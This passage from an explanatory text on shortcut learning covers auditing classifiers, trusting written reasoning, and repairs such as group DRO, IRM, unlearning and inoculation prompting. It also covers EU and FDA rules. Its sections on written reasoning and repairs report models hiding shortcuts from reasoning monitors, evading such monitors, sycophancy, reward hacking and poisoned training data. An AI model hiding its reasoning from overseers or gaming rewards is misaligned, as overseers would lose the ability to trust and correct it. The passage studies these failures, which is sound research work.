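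A later paper, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), presents a method that removes the need to listen to every clip. The method keeps the most influential tenth of each recording and silences the rest. Six audio models describe in words what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class. The method keeps a description if at least three of the six audio models support it.

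The researchers trained five classifiers, each on clips in which the target sound always came with a companion sound. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the companion sound. Each score averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier sorted correctly.

| Target | Companion | Score with companion | Score without | Descriptions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
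| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the classifiers had learned the shortcut, since their scores fell significantly without the companion sound. The method identified three of these shortcuts clearly. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", but an auditor would at least know what to listen for. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method did not report one. It also reported no companion sounds for five control classifiers trained without them.

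However, the test covered only five pairs, and the method avoided false alarms only for the companion sounds. For the applause control classifier, it also reported "beep" and "explosion". The explosion was probably the applause itself. The beep may have been music that broke off abruptly, since half of the 30 clips had music-related labels. Someone who did not know how the researchers had built the data would have had to investigate both.

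### Tracing and auditing language models

A language model can do so many things that it is hard to list its suspicious patterns. One approach is to start from an odd behaviour and search the training data for its source. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's use of metaphors about creatures this way, by comparing the rewards for answers with and without them, but it did so only after people had noticed the metaphors.

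Adebayo and colleagues' results with training-point ranking suggest that this order is hard to avoid. When they gave a flawed image model a picture containing the planted tag, the ranking brought up more training pictures with the tag, but they could run this test only because they knew which picture to choose. The ranking might also have reassured an unsuspecting user, because the pictures it brought up belonged to the expected class.

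Finding the right training examples may not be enough either. In subliminal learning, the examples that pass on a liking for wolves are lists of three-digit numbers. Even if a perfect tracing method led an investigator to those lists, reading them would not explain why the model likes wolves.

Researchers can sometimes search the data for possible wrong lessons before anyone notices a behaviour. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences used to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal always went with the same verdict. In another part, length and formatting distinguished the rejected answers. The experiment involved no trained model, so it shows only what a reward model could learn from such preferences.

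A fair test of these methods would be an audit in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team, not told what the fault is, tries to find it. Adebayo and colleagues ran such an audit on image models. Dubiński and colleagues' model trained on poisoned fish recipes shows why it would be hard with a language model. Suppose that one in 200 of an auditor's questions touched on fish, and that the model misbehaved on 8.7 per cent of those, as it did with the bored fishing party, and on no others. The auditor would see about one bad answer in 2,300 and might well dismiss it as an accident.

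### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model takes a shortcut, the shortcut may appear in this reasoning, where a person or another model can read it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement. The penalty had itself taught a wrong lesson, since a model can avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in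 its reasoning.

Reasoning can also mislead without any such penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested this with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the answer came before the argument. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 7 per cent. The rates were much lower for stronger models of the time, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. These rates cover only one kind of contradiction, and a model could also rationalise without contradicting itself.

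A model's written reasoning seems much more likely to reveal what the model is doing when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task. Emmons and colleagues gave models questions with a hint about the answer, and Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi draws a similar conclusion from Google's safety report. Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a reason to, but doing so makes the model worse at hard tasks.

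A model can associate familiar wording with an answer without any intermediate steps, so the association may never appear in its written reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about elaborate plans than about most of the wrong lessons models learn from hospital X-rays or sentence pairs. If a shortcut appears in the reasoning, that is good evidence that the model took it, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model did not.

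### Why errors stay hidden after release

Once a system is in use, its designers often cannot check its answers for mistakes, because they learn the right answers late or never. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it approves 1,000 loans a month and learns after two years whether each borrower has repaid, it will have approved 24,000 loans before it can fully judge the first month's.

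Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose an alarm correctly identifies 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 60 of them. The records will show 40 correct alarms and 60 false ones, as if those 60 patients had never been in danger. Treatment can likewise make a bad prediction look good, as it did with the asthma rule in hospital records.

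Even when correct answers are available, a high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise abusive comments and measured its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst. Each group consisted of either the abusive or the harmless comments that mentioned one of eight identities. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 59.0 per cent. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 55.7 per cent, although it relied less than BERT on shared words in sentence pairs, which suggests that a model that relies less on one shortcut may still depend on another.

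A system can fail on a small group of cases without any visible change in its average accuracy. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and its accuracy then falls to 50 per cent for a group that makes up 1 per cent of cases. Overall accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points. If staff check 1,000 cases a month, chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 0.9 points, so the drop will not stand out. Checking the group separately would help, but only about ten of the 1,000 cases would belong to it, and staff would have to know which group to check.

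The most basic difficulty in finding a wrong rule is that it often gives right answers. Each tagged picture of a horse that the horse classifier labelled correctly would have counted as a success. A shortcut produces errors only where the feature it relies on no longer predicts the right answer, which may be long after release or in a place where nobody is checking.

Operators can instead monitor the inputs without waiting for correct answers. This would catch a new type of camera in an eye clinic, but it would also flag many harmless changes. It can also miss harmful ones. Suppose half of an army's photographs are cloudy and half are sunny, and tanks, which used to appear mainly in the cloudy ones, start to appear equally often in both. The mix of bright and dark pictures stays the same, so a monitor that tracks brightness will detect no change, even though the accuracy of a tank detector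 that relies on the weather falls to chance.

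## How a wrong lesson is corrected

Designers who know which feature a system wrongly relies on can change its training data, its training objective or the finished network. A successful repair often lowers the system's score on the test it originally passed. In the blurred pictures of stars and moons, position gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and shape 85 per cent. The position rule scores 100 per cent on the pictures where position gives the right answer and 0 on the rest, while the shape rule scores 85 per cent on both groups. Replacing position with shape therefore raises worst-group accuracy from 0 to 85 per cent but lowers accuracy on the ordinary held-out test from 95 to 85 per cent.

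### Giving more weight to the exceptions

The simplest repair is *rebalancing*. Suppose the collection has 10,000 pictures, and position misleads in 500 of them. If the designers keep those 500 and a random 500 of the others, position matches the answer half the time and its weight falls to ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. However, this discards nine-tenths of the data. They could instead keep every picture and count each of the 500 exceptions 19 times, but a large network may then just memorise the exceptions.

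*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples. Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average penalty in whichever group g is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], averaged over (x, y) drawn from group g

With stars and moons, relying on position at all lowers the penalty in one group and raises it in the other, so the best solution does not use position. In practice, the training procedure keeps a weight for each group and increases that weight when the group's penalty is high.

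Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried this on three datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" were a clue to contradiction. The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

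| Collection | Ordinary training | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO did not help on CelebA and helped very little on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the penalty was close to zero in every group and group DRO had nothing left to improve. Stopping training early prevented this memorisation, but it did not help without group DRO. An ordinary network stopped early on Waterbirds classified only 6.7 per cent of its worst group correctly. Combining the two methods worked on all three datasets, though it lowered average accuracy by between one and four points.

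Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a repair that takes less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They assumed that a network trained on flawed data still learns the intended feature, but that its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gives the shortcut too much weight. If so, the designers can retrain only the last layer on a small balanced set. The pictures in that set should be new to the network, because it may already have memorised the exceptions in its training data. The method cannot supply a feature that the network never learned, as would happen under severe gradient starvation.

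The balanced set also has to be large enough. Ahsan and colleagues tested this on the skin photographs in which coloured bandages were a sign of a harmless lesion. One of their networks, a ResNet-50, recognised 33.5 per cent of cancers photographed with a bandage. Retraining its last layer on 25 labelled pictures from each group reduced this to 20.6 per cent, while retraining it on 200 from each group raised it to 73.0 per cent.

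Their own method reached 74.9 per cent with 25 pictures per group. They trained a second small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the classifier's internal numbers into a longer list in which each number ideally stands for one feature. They set the 1 per cent of entries most closely associated with bandages to zero and translated the list back, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. On an older type of network the advantage disappeared once there were 100 labels per group, so the result probably depends on how clearly the network separates bandages from everything else.

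### Looking for what stays constant

All these methods need *group labels*, which record whether the shortcut is present in each example, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. With *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), designers need only data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, and don't have to specify how the environments differ.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It divides a network into a part Φ, which extracts features, and a final classifier w, which turns them into an answer. Training minimises the total risk over all environments under one condition:

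min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is also the best classifier for Φ in each environment e taken alone

Colored MNIST, the collection of red and green digits, shows why this might work. Colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, so its proper weight was 2.20 in the first and 1.39 in the second. Shape predicted the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in both parts, so only a classifier that uses shape alone can be the best in both. In the original experiments, ordinary training scored about 17 per cent on a test with the colours mostly reversed, and IRM scored about 67 per cent.

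IRM works only if the shortcut varies between environments. If colour had matched the label 90 per cent of the time in both parts, nothing would have led IRM to drop it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that even in a simple linear model, IRM may need more environments than there are shortcuts. For more complex models, they proved that a solution can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary network on data that differs enough from the training data.

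*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that infer the environments when nobody has recorded them. But no analysis of the training data alone can identify the shortcut, because two worlds can produce exactly the same data and differ in which feature will remain reliable. Designers have to add other information, even if it is only an assumption.

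IRM has also performed disappointingly in experiments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and other methods on seven image collections, and none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Delzer and Bender note that later comparisons have also had mixed results. These results show that designers cannot count on IRM in general. They don't show that it fails when its assumptions hold, because such benchmarks test many kinds of change at once.

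### Repairs with very few exceptions

Group DRO and last-layer retraining have mostly succeeded on collections with dozens or hundreds of exceptions to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested them with far fewer. They gave most of their networks 1,000 pictures, in which a shortcut matched the answer 98 per cent of the time. Each rare group had eight pictures for training and two for *validation* (choosing between versions of the network). The other networks used a real collection of 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size is a shortcut for their stage of development.

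The table shows accuracy averaged over four groups, so a network that relies entirely on the shortcut would score about 50 per cent. The last column is for a method that generates new exceptions.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Generated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
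| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colouring | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Stage of follicle, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

Retraining the last layer barely helped with the squares, because the network had already memorised the 32 pictures in the balanced set. It helped much more with the follicles, where the set had 93 pictures per group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both older methods. Delzer and Bender had no new pictures for retraining the last layer, and they applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start.

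Validation was a problem for nearly every method. With two pictures in a group, accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A version of the network that guesses on that group will get both right a quarter of the time. If designers try 20 such versions and their guesses are independent, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one will get both right. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were too optimistic and sometimes pointed to the wrong version.

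Those results also assume correct group labels. When the researchers used SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, to infer the labels, they got nothing usable for four of their nine datasets. In the smiling task, only 20 per cent of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. *ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, presents a method meant to work without such labels. It looks for features shared by pictures from different classes that the network wrongly puts in the same class, then retrains the last layer to ignore those features. The method still needs held-out pictures that the network misclassifies because of the shortcut.

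When the training data contains too few exceptions to a wrong lesson, designers can generate more. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a person who knows the subject, then checks the result. Suppose the network now classifies a serious face as smiling, but the generator has only made the watermark bolder. The teacher labels the face as not smiling, and the picture joins the training data as one of the missing exceptions. The method can work even when the original data contains no such exceptions, because the generator creates them.

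The correction depends on what the teacher knows. When the teacher answered at random, the corrected network's accuracy fell to chance. A human teacher improved the network in a test with the simple squares, but in most of the experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. Anyone who had such data could have used it to train the original system. The correction also depends on the generator. With three alternative generators, the corrected network did no better than the original on the tissue pictures, and sometimes did worse.

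Bender devised the method and is an author of both studies, which share many of their figures, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The reproducibility study does report a clear failure on a version of the tissue data with a single rare group, where generated exceptions left average accuracy at 75.4 per cent but reduced accuracy on the worst group from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. The researchers could not tell from the altered pictures what had gone wrong, though a pathologist might have been able to.

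### When removing one shortcut makes things worse

Data often contains several shortcuts, and designers may know about only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, reported that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. In one of their datasets, the type of car was correlated with both the background and a nearby object. Steinmann and colleagues warn that the usual tests miss this problem because they check only whether a model avoids the shortcut its designers already knew about.

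Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that uses the same log-odds as the stars and moons. Suppose, with invented figures, that shape is right 85 per cent of the time (a weight of 1.73), position 90 per cent (2.20) and colour 80 per cent (1.39). Take a picture with a clear shape, a misleading position and a helpful colour. The evidence for the right answer is

1.73 − 2.20 + 1.39 ≈ 0.9

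so the network gets it right. If the designers remove colour, the total falls to about −0.5 and the network gets the same picture wrong. It relies on position no more than it did before, but colour had been helping shape to outvote position.

The repair does not make the worst case worse in this model. When position and colour both mislead, the total is about −1.9 before the repair and −0.5 after it, so the network is wrong either way. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as designers remove more shortcuts, even though accuracy for some other groups can fall along the way. If the designers had removed position first, shape would have outweighed colour (1.73 against 1.39), and the network would have classified every picture with a clear shape correctly. Designers should therefore start with the shortcut that has the largest weight, and they may not have to remove them all.

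These proofs are for simple linear models, though Alavi saw the predicted pattern in image networks trained on pictures with planted shortcuts. In the simulations, 98.4 per cent of the predicted declines occurred when the designers edited every training example, but only 35 per cent occurred when they edited half. With half the examples edited, the network still relied somewhat on the removed shortcuts.

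An automatic image editor meant to replace only the background might also turn a cat into a dog and leave the label as "cat". In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. The intended feature now contradicted one label, so the model could fit every example only by using the remaining shortcuts. Discouraging the model from fitting every example perfectly made it tolerate some errors again. Alavi's full procedure, with AI-generated edits, did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse than the same procedure with exact edits.

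### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* rewards a language model for giving similar answers to different versions of a question, or for agreeing with itself across several attempts. It avoids the cost of collecting correct answers from people, and it might seem well suited to removing a habit that depends on irrelevant wording. Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given a flaw.

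One of the flaws, sycophancy, was itself a wrong lesson learned from data. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The users were always right, so "agree with the user" fitted the data as well as "check the arithmetic" did, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25 per cent of runs, compared with 63 per cent for reward hacking and 72 per cent for emergent misalignment.

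A model that always agrees with the user is already consistent across different wordings of a question, so training it on its own answers can strengthen the habit. Reward hacking took many forms in these models, so consistency training had less to reinforce. This is only part of the explanation. When Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer of their own to each question, without choosing between attempts, reward hacking fell about as much and sycophancy did not rise. Choosing or refining the answers therefore seems to be what strengthened sycophancy.

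Consistency training was also tested on an ordinary shortcut, in restaurant reviews where the word "ambiance" went with particular ratings. It reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut in half of the runs, which is what chance would produce. Its effect on sycophancy depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base versions of Llama and hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions.

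### Filtering, unlearning and inoculation

Developers of language models can try to remove the cause of a wrong lesson before training, stop the model from learning it during training, or remove the lesson afterwards.

Filtering the training data can have lasting effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps, much longer than models that had received safeguards only after pretraining. The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Biological weapons are easy to filter for because the subject is known in advance and has a recognisable vocabulary. A filter is much less useful against a preference for wolves that one model passes to another through lists of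 numbers.

*Unlearning* means trying to make a trained model forget something. The sure way is to train it again from the beginning without the relevant data, but for a large model this takes a great deal of computation. Other methods need less, and adjust the existing parameters until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the information was gone. After applying unlearning methods to a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy, although the retraining had not included the answers to the test questions, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

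Wrong lessons are harder to unlearn than facts, because there is often no particular set of examples to forget. In the tank story, every photograph supported the rule about the weather. Making the network forget any one of them would not remove the rule, and making it forget them all would leave it unable to detect tanks. Correcting the rule requires training the network on new photographs that contradict it.

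In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the prompts used in fine-tuning, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developers want only the capitals. If they state in each training prompt that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English afterwards.

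This probably works for the same reason that gradient starvation occurs. With the instruction in the prompt, the model is already likely to answer in Spanish, so Spanish answers cause little error and training does little to make Spanish a general habit. Wichers and colleagues tested the same idea in another 2025 paper, with flaws that included sycophancy and code written only to pass the visible tests. Instructions that brought out a flaw more strongly before training were better at keeping it from becoming a general habit.

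When MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the wider misalignment that usually followed fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Jose and Stastny used a similar prompt, which also stopped the misalignment from spreading.

However, the model may learn to misbehave when it sees text that resembles the instruction, as Dubiński and colleagues' model sometimes did when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class. Inoculation also requires developers to describe the flaw before training, so it cannot protect against one they have not foreseen.

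### Repairing a system already in use

The quickest repair to a released model is a patch, such as OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins. Developers can add one within hours and remove it as easily. But the habit remains in the model's parameters, and the instruction works only where the developers control the prompt. It may also work only in part, as when Shao and colleagues told agents to treat misleading memories merely as references.

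A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic update of April 2025, and it worked because the previous version was still available and was less sycophantic. A rollback cannot fix a detector that has relied on hospital markings since its first version, because every earlier version has the same fault. Restoring an agent's old model may also leave its stored notes in place, and the agent can relearn the bad rule from them.

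Retraining can remove the cause of a wrong lesson, but only if the designers change the data or the objective. If the data rewards the shortcut, a new network will learn it again. If several rules fit the data equally well, the new network may make different mistakes, as D'Amour and colleagues' kidney models did. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version could not then assume the same warning signs applied to the new one. A retrained system therefore needs both the stress test that exposed the original flaw and a case-by-case comparison with the old version to find new errors.

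Correcting one model does not correct its copies. If a developer has published a model's parameters for download, nobody can recall them. Other people may also have fine-tuned the model, which does not necessarily remove the flaw. A flaw can also reach a successor through training data generated by the faulty model, or because the successor is already in training when somebody finds the cause, as happened with GPT-5.5 and the goblins. To find every affected system, developers would need records of which model each one was built from and which models' outputs it was trained on.

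### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are and by what measure.

The article also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must have measures to deal with any such feedback loop. For the patrol software that learned from the crimes its own patrols found, that could mean adjusting the crime records to account for where the police had patrolled. The duty does not require a particular method, and it covers only feedback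 loops. Wrong lessons in a system that no longer learns fall under the general requirement of robustness and under Article 10, which requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place where people will use the system.

The Act as adopted set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

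A repair can also create a legal problem, because a regulator approved the system as it was before the repair. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and included them in the original assessment.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress added it to the law in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance on AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. It has three parts:

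- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests an update must pass and how it will reach users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. The maker of an eye-disease detector could, for example, plan to retrain it for new types of camera. If the manufacturer later discovers an unforeseen shortcut, the repair may fall outside the plan and need a new application, leaving the faulty version in use in the meantime. A plan that allows retraining on data from more hospitals would cover more of these repairs. But the tests in the protocol have to change as well, because a detector that relies on recognising the hospital will still pass tests that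 use only the original hospitals' X-rays.
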